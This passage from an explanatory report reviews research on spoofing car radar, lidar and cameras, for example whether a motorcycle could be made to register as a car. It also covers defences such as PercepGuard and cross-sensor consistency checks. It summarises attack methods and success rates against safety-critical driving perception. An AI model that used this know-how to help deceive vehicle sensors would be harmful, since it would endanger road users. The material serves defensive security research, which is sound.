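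*mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, describes a device that works this way. It captures the radar's signal, alters the frequency and sends it back, so it doesn't have to synchronise its clock with the radar's. Vennam and colleagues found that large changes in frequency mainly set the apparent distance and very small ones set the apparent speed, so they could choose the two independently. They also adjusted the strength of the returned signal, because a vehicle that seems closer should have a stronger echo.

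The researchers tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar mounted on a vehicle, and it worked at up to 100 m, even when the vehicles were moving. It changed the vehicle's apparent distance and speed, but the researchers did not try to change its apparent type. In principle, a motorcycle could carry a device that returned several echoes at different depths, which might make the motorcycle seem longer. The echoes would all come from the motorcycle's direction, though, so they would not make it seem wider.

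Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) instead transmitted imitation chirps in *MadRadar*. The timing must be precise, since an error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false object by 3 m. Their system observes six frames (bursts of chirps) from the target radar, works out the pattern and predicts when the next frame will start. It needs no prior knowledge of the radar's settings, which makes it a black-box attack.

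The system could add false objects, remove real ones, and appear to move an object by doing both at once. Removal works because radar software detects objects by comparing the signal in each cell with the average level around it. Interference that raises this average can leave a real vehicle below the detection threshold. In simulations and tests with a radio prototype, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In 90% of cases, the false object was within 1.09 m of the intended distance and 0.12 m/s of the intended speed.

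An error of 1.09 m is small enough to place a phantom vehicle in a lane, but it matters more for a disguise because it spans about seven range cells on a radar with 1 GHz of bandwidth. If the same timing error shifted all the false echoes together, they could keep the right spacing but would no longer line up with the motorcycle. Hunt and colleagues worked only with distance and speed, not direction or type.

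### Attacks with no transmitter

Surfaces that absorb or redirect radio waves can also alter an echo. In *MetaWave* (2023), Chen, Li and colleagues made tags that absorb the signal, reflect it strongly or filter it by polarisation (the direction in which the waves vibrate). They chose each tag's design and position by computer simulation, then tested the tags in 20 real environments. The tags could hide objects or create false ones. They could also change an object's measured distance, with a success rate of up to 97%, its direction (up to 96%) and its speed (up to 91%). The researchers did not test whether a tag could change how an object is classified.

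The reflecting tags work because the radar's resolution is coarse. A 24 GHz sensor of the kind Chen and colleagues describe cannot separate two surfaces if their distances from it differ by less than 0.75 to 0.9 m, so a strong echo from a tag can mask a weaker one from the object beside it. That could hide a motorcycle's true position, but it would not make the motorcycle look as large as a car, because it merges two echoes into one instead of spreading them out.

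*TileMask* (2023), by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, is the study closest to the motorcycle question because they attacked neural networks that classify objects. They designed small objects with metal surfaces at many angles, which changed how strongly parts of a vehicle reflected radar. They fixed two of these, with a total area of 0.06 m², to the back of a parked sedan and drove a radar-equipped car towards it from 20 m away to 2 m. Across 40 runs, the neural network RODNet detected the unmodified sedan in 95% of frames. With the objects attached, it detected the sedan in 7% of frames, and in none beyond 8 m.

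| Attack | What it changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennam and colleagues | distance, speed | commercial 24 GHz radar on a vehicle | worked at up to 100 m |
| Hunt and colleagues | presence, distance, speed | simulations and a radio prototype | over 95% success |
| Chen and colleagues | presence, distance, direction, speed | 20 real environments | up to 91% to 97% success |
| Zhu and colleagues | presence | drives towards a parked sedan | detection fell from 95% to 7% |

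Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler methods. When they attached two flat metal-covered boards at random angles, with twice the total area, the network still detected the car in 93% of frames. A computer search for the best size, position and angle lowered that only to 70%. Corner reflectors send back much more of the signal than these boards do, but the result suggests that a crude change to a vehicle's echo often has little effect on a neural network.

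An earlier spoofing method also did poorly, hiding the car in only 15% of frames when the researchers added its false signal to the radar data. They explain that the method can fool software that looks for the strongest reflection, but the network recognises a pattern of reflection strengths across the vehicle, which the false signal left intact. This is a reason for caution about the high success rates of transmitter attacks, because researchers measured many of them without a neural network that classifies objects.

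The shaped objects also worked because the network relies on patterns. Zhu and colleagues found that a few small areas on the back of the car had most of the influence on the result. In principle, an attacker could search for surfaces that make the network more likely to report a "car" or "truck" rather than nothing. Zhu and colleagues did not try this, and a motorcycle has much less usable surface than a sedan.

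Objects designed for one vehicle don't always work on another. In simulations, objects made for the first sedan hid two other sedans in 85% and 89% of frames, but an SUV in only 38%. When the researchers tested the objects on three networks they hadn't designed them for, the success rate fell to between 50% and 72%.

A failed disguise could be worse for the rider than none, because altering a motorcycle's echoes without knowing how the software will respond could make the motorcycle harder to detect. In a separate test, smaller objects of the same kind cut RODNet's detection of a walking person from 89% of frames to 5%.

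### Changing the chirps

A radar can make false signals harder to prepare by unpredictably varying how steeply its chirps rise, how long they last or when they start, so a prepared signal that an attacker replays will not match them. It can also pause to check whether any "echoes" arrive while it is silent.

A radar can also test whether an object is real by changing the slope of its chirps, because a real vehicle's measured position doesn't depend on the slope. Suppose a device alters the frequency by enough to make a motorcycle seem 10 m closer. If the radar's next chirps rise 20% more steeply and the device doesn't adjust, the error shrinks to 8.3 m and the false vehicle jumps by 1.7 m.

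Both transmitter attacks were designed with such defences in mind. The device that Vennam and colleagues built returns the radar's own signal, so it stops transmitting whenever the radar does, and it keeps re-estimating the slope so that it can adjust. Hunt and colleagues report success against basic randomisation of the chirps, but their system needs six frames to learn a pattern, or about a third of a second at the frame rate of Patel's radar. A radar that chose new settings for every frame should be harder to predict, though it might not be if it reused a short list of settings.

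Randomised chirps don't protect a radar against tags, shaped objects or corner reflectors. These return whatever the radar sends, so an attacker doesn't have to predict the signal, just as a mirror returns a lidar's coded pulses.

### Sharper radar

Finer resolution helps against both kinds of attack because the attacker must then reproduce more details. Hunt and colleagues say the latest car radars have a range resolution as fine as 4 cm. At that resolution, a 4.5 m car spans more than 100 range cells. A radar that could separate directions one degree apart would divide the scene at 30 m into strips about half a metre wide. A car would cover three or four strips and a motorcycle one or two. To fill the remaining strips, the attacker would need echoes from either side of the motorcycle, but a frame wide enough to hold reflectors there would make the motorcycle wider.

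Sharper data won't stop every attack. A network that learns from finer patterns may still depend on a few small areas, as RODNet did, and the attacker then has finer patterns to alter. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) survey attacks on radio sensing in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*. They cover better signal design, safer network training and comparison with other types of sensor as defences, and call for security standards specific to radio sensing.

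### Could a reflector help riders?

A rider might fit a reflector just to be noticed. Damon and colleagues write that until recently most collision-avoidance systems could not intervene for a motorcyclist, and that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, planned its first motorcycle tests for 2023. The Connected Motorcycle Consortium's *Powered Two Wheeler Conspicuity* (2022) reviews how well car sensors detect motorcycles and considers radar technology and radio messages as ways to improve detection.

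Road tests of reflectors on motorcycles are hard to find, but the radar equation gives a rough idea of the benefit. Raising the cross-section from 10 m² to 38 m² would let a radar receive an equally strong echo from about 40% farther away. This would help most when the radar detects a motorcycle late because its echo is weak, and less when the software discards the echo or merges it with that of a nearby car.

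## Does combining cameras, lidar and radar expose the deception?

Cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical properties, so a disguise that works on one often doesn't affect the others. A printed pattern changes the colours in a camera image but barely changes the lidar points. A laser can add lidar points but not a car body in the camera image. A corner reflector strengthens the radar echo but has little other effect. To pass for a car on all three sensors at 30 m, a motorcycle would have to look about 240 pixels wide instead of 110, return about 65 extra lidar points and spread its radar echo over several metres of depth, all in the same place and at the same time.

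### How much does a second sensor help?

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much adding cameras helps against false lidar points. They added up to 200 points, arranged like partly hidden cars, to KITTI recordings, ignoring what the camera showed. Such attacks work well on software that uses only lidar. Against three of the four models that combined lidar with camera images, they generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, because nothing in the picture matched the false points. The fourth model, EPNET, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Other models may also be more vulnerable, since the camera-lidar detector in the *ATLAS* benchmark accepted a larger share of phantoms.

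The benefit of combining sensors also depends on how many have to agree. Suppose an attacker has a separate trick for each of the three sensors, and each trick works in 30% of frames, independently of the others. If the software accepts a false object only when all three sensors detect it, the attack succeeds in 0.3³, or about 3%, of frames. If one sensor is enough, the attack succeeds in 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

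Requiring the sensors to agree that an object exists keeps out phantoms, but it makes real objects easier to hide, because an attacker has to blind only one sensor. Designers have no cautious default when the sensors disagree about an object's type, because mistaking a motorcycle for a truck can cause a crash, and so can the reverse.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose an adversarial pattern deceives the camera software but not the lidar or radar software. The odds in this example are invented. Before using any sensor data, the software considers a car and a motorcycle equally likely. The camera data favour a car by 1,000 to 1, meaning they are 1,000 times as likely to come from a car as from a motorcycle. The lidar data favour a motorcycle by 30 to 1, and the radar data do so by 3 to 1.

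| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds | 1,000 / (30 × 3) | car, about 11 to 1 |
| Take a majority vote | one sensor for car, two for motorcycle | motorcycle |
| Cap each sensor at 20 to 1, then multiply | 20 / (20 × 3) | motorcycle, 3 to 1 |

Multiplying the odds is the right method if they are accurate and the sensors make their mistakes independently. An attacker undermines the first condition by using an adversarial pattern, which can raise a neural network's score without making the object any more likely to be a car. In this example, a camera score of 0.999 (odds of 999 to 1) outweighs the other two sensors, while 0.98 (49 to 1) would not.

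A majority vote prevents one very confident sensor from deciding the result, but it treats weak evidence the same as strong evidence. If a corner reflector shifted the radar data to 1.1 to 1 in favour of a car, the vote would change to "car", even though the lidar data still strongly favoured a motorcycle.

The cap allows for a sensor being wrong for reasons its own software can't detect. A limit of 20 to 1 amounts to assuming a 5% chance that a fault or an attacker has made the camera software report a car regardless of what is there. The software would then report a motorcycle as a car at least 5% of the time, so a report of a car can be at most about 20 times (1 / 0.05) as likely when the vehicle is a car as when it is a motorcycle.

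Deception is surely much rarer than that in ordinary traffic, so the cap can cause errors when there is no attack. A real car half hidden behind another vehicle can return about as many lidar points as a motorcycle, and a coarse radar may not be able to tell the two apart. The three sensors could then produce exactly the odds in the example. Multiplying them would give the right answer, but the vote and the cap would not.

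Real driving software rarely has a plainly stated rule for resolving conflicts between sensors. Apollo and the older Autoware.AI combine the results from each sensor with hand-written rules for matching objects and deciding which sensor takes priority. A network that fuses the data earlier has no written rule, so researchers have to create a conflict between sensors and test how the network handles it.

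### When the camera outweighs the other sensors

In one such test, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that camera errors did much more damage than radar errors. The researchers ran five camera-radar models on nuScenes recordings, altering the data from one sensor at a time. The table shows how much mean average precision (mAP) fell for RADIANT and CRN, the two models that detect objects. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many real objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct.

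| Change to the data | Fall in RADIANT's score | Fall in CRN's score |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical blur in the front camera, weakest setting | 20% | 14% |
| Vertical blur in the front camera, strongest setting | 25% | 25% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 3% |
| False radar points added, equal to 50% of the real ones | 2% | 7% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% |

The table probably understates the damage from blur, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars also have cameras facing other directions. For most kinds of strong blur, RADIANT's score leveled off at about 0.27 and CRN's at about 0.35, possibly because the models lost nearly everything in the front view but still worked normally elsewhere.

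The other three models estimate distance, and blur affected them even more. The weakest vertical blur made one model's average error 3.5 times as large. Radar distances that were wrong by 200% increased the same model's error by only 13%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. In object detection, the software commonly starts with objects proposed by the camera network and keeps only the radar points that match them. This filters out many false radar points, but it also limits how much radar can correct a camera error. If the camera network proposed a car where there was a motorcycle, the software might discard the radar data that didn't fit or give it less weight. In the odds example, this would be like capping the radar but not the camera.

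The radar results may make radar look safer than it is, because Zhou and colleagues did not design their false data to fool a particular network. The shaped objects in *TileMask* were designed to do that, and they almost eliminated a radar network's detections of a parked car. Zhou and colleagues also measured general damage to perception, so their study doesn't show whether an attacker could choose which wrong label a vehicle gets.

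Lidar provides much denser data than radar, but the camera can still be the weak point in a system that combines camera and lidar. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), by Cheng, Choi and colleagues, describes attacks through the camera alone on six camera-lidar models, all of which were vulnerable. The researchers identified the parts of the image that most influenced each model, then designed printable patches to exploit them. One form of the attack cut mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Another targeted a single object and cut its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, low enough for many systems to ignore the object.

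The second result involved hiding an object rather than changing its type. It still matters for the motorcycle question because nobody had tampered with the lidar data. The models received the object's real lidar points, but those points weren't enough to keep its score up.

### False points in the camera's line of sight

An attacker can also alter only the lidar data, so that they still match the camera image. A car's outline in a single image could come from a car at many distances. These possible positions lie in a frustum, a region shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off. In their frustum attack, Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points inside this region, in front of or behind a real vehicle.

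In one example, a real car 25 m away returned 238 lidar points. The researchers added 20 false points in a random cluster about 7 m behind it. A camera-lidar model then placed the car at the false points instead of at its true position. The model had detected a vehicle in the camera image but matched it to the wrong lidar points when estimating its distance.

They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI recordings, using three lidar-only models and four camera-lidar models. They called a vehicle "attackable" if at least one combination of point count (2 to 200) and position (from 10 m nearer than the vehicle to 30 m farther) produced a phantom. Nearly all vehicles 15 to 40 m away were attackable with every model. For most models, the minimum number of points needed averaged fewer than 20.

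These figures show that a weakness exists, but they aren't the success rate of a single attempt. On the road, an attacker wouldn't know which combination would work and couldn't try thousands of them on the same frame. But a random cluster of points worked about as well as points copied from a real car, which makes this attack easier than earlier ones that required precise placement.

Hallyburton and colleagues created phantoms, hid real vehicles and made vehicles appear at the wrong distance, but did not change a vehicle's type. In principle, though, false points behind a motorcycle could make it seem larger and farther away, which would endanger the rider in the same way as the striped patterns.

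The researchers tested part of the attack with real equipment. They aimed a laser at a lidar from behind a parked car and moved the false points to different distances along the line of sight. They repeated this with a moving car in place of the parked one, but the laser and the lidar stayed still. They acknowledge that nobody has fully demonstrated the attack with everything in motion.

A second camera could expose the false distance. In *WARNING* (2022), an announcement about the research from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, Hallyburton describes stereo cameras as a more reliable check, although a car would need several sets to cover every direction. The attacker would also have to deceive the stereo system, perhaps with a repeating pattern, and produce the same wrong distance in both sensors at the same time.

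### One object that affects every sensor

Coordinating a pattern with a laser is difficult, but a physical object can alter the data from several sensors at once. Its shape determines both where lidar points fall and how it appears in camera images, so the two sets of data match in position and time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* to design objects that neither a camera network nor a lidar network could detect.

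The researchers started with computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car. For each design, the computer calculated what the camera and lidar would record, what detection score each network would give the object, and which small changes in shape would lower both scores. It then made those changes and repeated the process. The final objects looked slightly worn or dented, with points on the surface moved by about 3.4 cm on average.

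The researchers placed the objects 7 m ahead of the car in 100 KITTI scenes and tested four pairs of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware.AI. They counted a success only when both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have detected it. The success rate was 100% for the cone and bench and 91% to 97% for the toy car. Random dents of about the same size succeeded only 8% of the time, so the attack depended on the objects' specific design rather than on damage in general.

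The physical tests were smaller:

- **Full-size cube, lidar only.** The lidar network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and a specially shaped one in 1 of 108.
- **Miniature cone, camera and lidar.** Both networks missed the specially shaped cone at 18 of 20 positions. At least one network detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them.
- **Full driving system, in simulation.** Apollo hit the specially shaped cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and never hit an ordinary one.

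These were white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knew the networks' internal details. However, an object designed to fool one pair of networks also fooled another about 75% of the time, which suggests that keeping the software secret offers limited protection if an attacker can find similar software. The researchers tested software that uses fixed rules to combine separate results from each sensor. They left networks that combine the sensor data internally for later work.

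Making both networks report a particular wrong type would be harder than making both miss an object. A designer can hide an object just by pushing each network's score below its threshold, but to turn a motorcycle into a car, the designer would have to make both networks choose the same false label and draw similar boxes while the motorcycle leaned and the viewing angle changed. *SABER* (2025) notes that other camera-lidar attacks, which attached specially shaped surfaces to vehicles, sometimes on the roof, were limited to a single view.

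Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. In 2024, Zhu, Miao and others published an attack on all three sensors. According to a review by Khan and colleagues, it used objects wrapped in metal foil to disrupt camera, lidar and radar data at the same time and get past the checks between them. The review classifies the attack's goal as hiding an object and gives no success rate.

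| Attack | Sensors altered | Effect on objects |
|---|---|---|
| *Fusion is Not Enough* | camera | detection scores fell |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | lidar | invented, hidden or moved |
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | camera and lidar | hidden |
| Zhu and others, 2024 | camera, lidar and radar | hidden |

No reported result shows any of these four attacks making combined sensors mistake one type of vehicle for another. One table in the review by Khan and colleagues lists all four as causing "misclassification", but the two fullest accounts, by Cao and colleagues and by Hallyburton and colleagues, describe no test for that mistake.

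### How thin is the evidence?

Only 7 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed in April 2026 attack combined sensors. Five of those concern detecting other objects, and two concern how a car works out its own position. Such studies are rare because attacking several sensors requires expensive equipment and precise timing, and companies don't usually let academic researchers examine the software that combines their sensor data.

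Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who expose a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. To show that this confidence might be misplaced, they simulated an attack on camera and lidar together. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a KITTI camera image and added a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place. The software detected the phantom pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene.

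This test is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues describe the software, PointPillars, as a fusion model, but elsewhere in their review they list it as lidar-only, as do Hallyburton and colleagues. If it used only lidar in this test, the false points would explain the result without the picture. The researchers report one example instead of a success rate, and they assume that an attacker could produce both false signals. On a real car, the camera's infrared filter would block much of the laser light meant to draw the pedestrian, and light strong enough to get through might overexpose the image.

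### Training the networks to resist

One defence is to make each network harder to fool before combining their results. Cao and colleagues retrained a camera network on images that included their specially shaped bench. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%, and the network still detected every ordinary bench. They could not retrain Apollo's networks because its training data are not public. A quicker form of adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the network learns, lowered the rate only to 95%.

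Blurring small details in the camera and lidar data worked slightly better for the cone, reducing the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting ordinary detection. But the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, and they note that earlier work had defeated all the filters they tried. The objects tested also belonged to known kinds of attack, so a network trained to detect dented benches may still fail to recognise a disguised motorcycle.

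Zhou and colleagues propose training the combined model on good data, data with one corrupted sensor, and data with one sensor missing. The model might then learn not to depend too heavily on the camera. They did not build this defence or measure how much it would reduce accuracy in normal conditions.

### Limiting one sensor's influence

The software could also change how much each sensor counts as the car drives. Zhou and colleagues outline a design that gives the camera and radar weights that add up to 1. If the image became blurred, the software would lower the camera's weight and raise the radar's. If one sensor became useless, the software could use only the other.

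Giving less weight to a sensor that appears unreliable should help with dirt, glare and damaged equipment, because the sensor's own data usually show that something is wrong. A good disguise produces no such signs. The deceived camera network could output a score of 0.999 from a sharp image, and nothing would prompt the software to reduce the camera's weight. A fixed cap on that weight would still help, since it applies however reliable the camera appears.

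An attacker could also make an accurate sensor seem unreliable. In the odds example, suppose a laser jams the lidar so that its data favour neither type. With the cap in place, the camera contributes 20 to 1 for a car and the radar 3 to 1 for a motorcycle, so the result changes to a car at about 7 to 1. Jamming a lidar is easier than creating false points that convincingly resemble a car, and newer lidars are vulnerable to jamming. A system that adjusts the weight of each sensor might increase the error by shifting weight from the jammed lidar to the deceived camera.

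### Keeping the disagreement visible

A third approach is to treat a conflict between sensors as information in itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest a score for conflicting distances:

e = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

Suppose the camera software places a motorcycle at 66 m, give or take 5 m, and the radar places it at 30 m, give or take 0.5 m. The estimates differ by 36 m and their uncertainties add up to 5.5 m, so the score is 36 / 5.5, or about 6.5. If the camera estimate had been 33 m, the score would be about 0.5, an ordinary disagreement. The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

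A high score shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing each sensor's data with what the software predicted from previous frames. If the camera's distance estimate suddenly jumped while the radar's changed smoothly, the camera would be more likely to be wrong. This wouldn't help much if a motorcycle was disguised from the moment it came into view, because there would be no earlier, accurate frames to compare it with. In that case, checking whether the object moves like its supposed type could add evidence.

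Attackers can evade consistency checks, and the checks can also create new weaknesses. The frustum attack gets past checks that compare the outlines found by a camera and a lidar, because its false points lie within the camera's outline. Hallyburton and colleagues also tested CARLO, the check that looks for laser beams passing through an object. By adding false points behind a real vehicle 50 m away, they made CARLO reject the vehicle in more than 40% of simulated attacks. An attacker can therefore also use a check that deletes suspicious objects to hide a motorcycle.

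Keeping the object and passing the conflict to the planner would be safer. In the capped example, the planner would receive a 75% chance of a motorcycle and a 25% chance of a car instead of a single label. It could then choose a path that is safe in both cases. If the sensors disagreed about whether a vehicle was a motorcycle or a truck, the planner could leave room for a truck's width while assuming the vehicle might brake as quickly as a motorcycle. If they disagreed about distance, it could use the shorter estimate.

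If the planner drove more cautiously whenever the sensors disagreed, an attacker could make the car slow down or leave more space with a pattern that fooled only the camera. A motorcyclist who wanted extra room might get it this way even though the lidar and radar had correctly identified the motorcycle. Ordinary sensor errors would also make the car hesitant.

Choosing the right response is still an open problem. When the Duke team announced the frustum attack in 2022, Hallyburton told the Pratt School of Engineering that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether lidar and stereo-camera data agree, or what a car should do if they don't. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed a framework that addresses both questions, but they also left the testing to future work.

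## Can the car notice that an object does not move or fit like its supposed type?

An object's type limits its size and how it can move. A pedestrian can't keep pace with traffic at 60 km/h, and a car can't drive through a gap narrower than itself. Software can therefore check a label against the object's size and motion, whatever trick produced the label. These checks work well when camera software labels a car as a person, but they should work less well when it labels a motorcycle as a car, because both travel at the same speeds in the same lanes.

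### How PercepGuard tests a label

When camera software reports a person straight ahead, the object could be a pedestrian crossing the road while the self-driving car waits, or a car ahead that the software has mislabeled. It takes more than one frame to tell which. If the object stays in the middle of the picture while the self-driving car travels at 40 mph (64 km/h), it is almost certainly a vehicle.

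Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), describe PercepGuard, a check that learns such patterns from recorded traffic. It works in five steps:

1. The car's ordinary software detects an object, labels it and tracks it from frame to frame.
2. PercepGuard reduces each bounding box to four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width.
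3. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, takes in the boxes one at a time. After each box it updates a running summary of the track: new summary = R(new box, old summary), where R is a function the network has learned.
4. A final layer turns the summary into a score for each type, such as 78% for car, 5% for person and 1% for bike.
5. If the top-scoring type differs from the detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

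The check never uses the pixels inside the box, so it doesn't depend on whether the attacker used a printed pattern, a screen or a projector.

Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, using five types: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On recordings with no attack, it classified objects correctly 95% of the time, so its false-alarm rate was 5%. It needed about five frames. The researchers equate that to 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames per second, but their test videos had five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of traffic.

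### Attacks that also change the box

The researchers then added adversarial patterns to the recordings to make a detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the attacks that fooled the detector when the attacker didn't know about PercepGuard. It could catch them because the boxes labeled as people still had the shape and movement of boxes around cars.

An adaptive attacker can design a pattern that also makes the box tall and narrow, like a person's. The pattern doesn't have to change the object's apparent movement, because a car ahead that matches the self-driving car's speed stays almost still in the picture, as a person would in front of a stationary car. Against this attacker, detection fell to about 86% with the largest patterns, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the recordings.

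Man and colleagues countered this by also giving the network the self-driving car's speed and the object's speed relative to the car. No pedestrian can stay a fixed distance ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. They tested this version in the driving simulator Carla, and also let the attacker tamper with the sensors that supplied the speeds.

| What the adaptive attacker altered | Speed data in the check | Attacks detected |
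|---|---|---|
| Camera (BDD100K recordings) | no | 85.7% |
| Camera (simulator) | yes | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar (simulator) | yes | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor (simulator) | yes | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor (simulator) | yes | 72.7% |

The car's own speed mattered more than the relative speed from lidar, because the network can already estimate relative speed from how fast the box grows or shrinks. The car's own speed is also harder to falsify, since known attacks on speed sensors work only from a few centimetres away.

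The 86% and 99% figures come from different data, so the rise is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The simulator test had only three types of object (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs), and its false-alarm rate was 8%, compared with 5% on the BDD100K recordings. On those recordings, PercepGuard caught 99% of adaptive attacks only with the smallest patterns tested.

Speed data also helped against a much stronger simulated attacker, who could alter everything in the picture except the sky. PercepGuard caught 42% of these attacks on the BDD100K recordings without speed data, and 97% in the simulator with it.

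On real roads and in a parking garage, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. The researchers used a screen on the back of a pickup truck, or a projector in the car behind, to make the truck register as a person or a stop sign. In the two attacks it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The adaptive patterns in these road tests were small, and simulated attacks with patterns of about that size had failed nearly every time. A pattern as large as the most successful simulated ones would have needed a screen three times as wide, so the road tests don't show whether PercepGuard would catch attacks that use patterns that large.

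### When the label says "car" and the object is a motorcycle

The speed data that helped PercepGuard so much would help little here, because a motorcycle can travel at any speed a car normally does. Man and colleagues did not test this case. They had no separate class for motorcycles, and they report only overall accuracy, not accuracy by type. In the simulator every vehicle belonged to one class, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the system tells vehicles apart. The researchers argue that broad groups are enough for safety because cars, buses and trucks behave alike. If designers put motorcycles in the same group, a motorcycle labelled as a truck would never raise an alarm.

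A check trained on motorcycles as a separate type could still use other clues. The table compares a motorcycle with a car, using the same dimensions as before.

| Clue | Motorcycle | Car | When the clue disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the box divided by its height, from behind | 0.53 | 1.24 | the disguise also widens the box |
| Lean in a bend of 50 m radius at 54 km/h | about 25 degrees, inwards | a few degrees, outwards | on a straight road |
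| Room to move sideways in a 3.5 m lane | 1.35 m each way | 0.88 m each way | the rider stays in the middle |
| Speed in moving traffic | same as a car | same as a motorcycle | always |

The shape of the box is the strongest clue. If a pattern changed only the label, the tracked box would still be about half as wide as it was tall, which fits a bike or a pedestrian much better than a car. To avoid an alarm, the disguise would have to stretch the box too. Man and colleagues measured how much change this takes by adjusting 181 box sequences directly until the network's output changed. In more than 87% of them, the altered and original boxes had an intersection over union of 0.5 or less. Stretching a motorcycle's box to the size of a car's gives 0.44, so the disguise would need a distortion of roughly that size. This is difficult for a printed pattern, which can't cover the road and sky on either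 side of the motorcycle.

Leaning could expose even a stretched box. A motorcycle in a steady turn leans at an angle θ given by

tan θ = v² / (g·r)

where v is its speed, r the radius of the bend and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 m/s in a bend of 50 m radius, θ is about 25 degrees, which moves the rider's head about 0.6 m sideways relative to the tyres. A car's body stays nearly upright. The box of a real motorcycle therefore gets wider and lower in every bend, and a false car-sized box might change in the same way. But PercepGuard's four numbers describe only an upright rectangle, so it could pick up a lean only indirectly. Software that estimated the angle itself would have a better chance.

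Lane position is a useful check on an object's type only in some traffic. If two cars 1.75 m wide are in the middle of neighbouring lanes 3.5 m wide, the gap between them is also 1.75 m. A motorcycle can ride through it with almost half a metre to spare on each side, but another car can't. An object labelled "car" that moves between two lines of traffic must have been given the wrong label, the wrong size or both. On an open freeway, a motorcycle in the middle of its lane moves much like a car, so motion alone would provide very little evidence of a wrong label.

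### Checking size and visible parts

A system can learn more by measuring an object in metres than by following its box in the picture. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) first converts each detection into a 3D position and size. It then collects three kinds of evidence: the object's dimensions and surface texture, its behaviour over time (such as turning right), and its relation to nearby traffic (such as following another car). A statistical model treats the objects as points in a network, links those that interact, and finds the set of labels that best fits all the evidence. For each type of object, the model learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence. If the model's label for an object differs from the detector's, the system can raise an alarm and also replace the detector's label.

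Size should be the most useful evidence against a disguised motorcycle, since few cars are as narrow as 0.8 m. But PhySense works mainly from camera images, so a pattern that made the motorcycle seem farther away would also make it seem wider, and the size check could support the false label. Measuring the width with lidar would avoid this problem.

Yu and colleagues report that PhySense detected more than 99% of wrong labels and corrected 98% on average in tests on recorded and simulated driving. They also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours past real vehicles with printed, displayed and projected patterns. The results were similar, though slightly worse when other objects blocked the view.

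*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), whose team includes several of PercepGuard's designers, checks whether an object has the parts its label implies. Its software locates the wheels, roof and bumpers of a vehicle, or the head, torso and limbs of a person, then tries to pair each set of parts with a tracked object. An object labelled "person" that has bumpers and a roof is a mismatch. The researchers chose part-finding software with different weaknesses from the detector's, so that a pattern designed to fool one would be less likely to fool the other. A second network checks that the parts keep moving together in a plausible way.

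This approach seems well suited to the motorcycle question. A rider's helmet 0.3 m wide covers about 41 pixels at 30 m with the example camera, and a car doesn't have a helmet and shoulders above its tail light. But the check would need to allow for a mixture of human and vehicle parts on a real motorcycle, or it would raise false alarms about every rider. It would also have much less visible detail to use at night, when the tail-light theory is most plausible.

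Muller and colleagues designed VOGUES mainly to catch attacks that move an object's box to the wrong place or make its track disappear. It detected 99.5% of attacks in digital tests and about 94% in physical ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.78% in driving scenes. These figures are weak evidence of how well it would catch a changed vehicle type. It is also unclear how much harder VOGUES is for an adaptive attacker to fool. According to the paper's summary, the attacker needs a pattern 30 times the strength of earlier ones, but according to its introduction, the pattern must be 49.9% stronger than in an ordinary attack.

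### Treating a shaky box as evidence

A pattern that fools a detector often makes the bounding box jump around. Man and colleagues found that their adaptive patterns made the boxes less stable on the road than in simulation, which made the patterns easier to detect. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a defence that uses this instability. It separates an object's steady movement from its rapid jitter and compares both with the object's appearance.

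The software produces two sets of scores, one from the object's appearance and one from its position, dimensions, speed and acceleration. It measures the conflict between them with a quantity called TAME energy:

E = sum over all types of (A − M) · ln(A / M)

A is a type's score based on appearance, and M is its score based on motion and size. If the two sets of scores match, E is zero. If E is above 0.2, the software discards the label based on appearance and uses the one based on motion and size.

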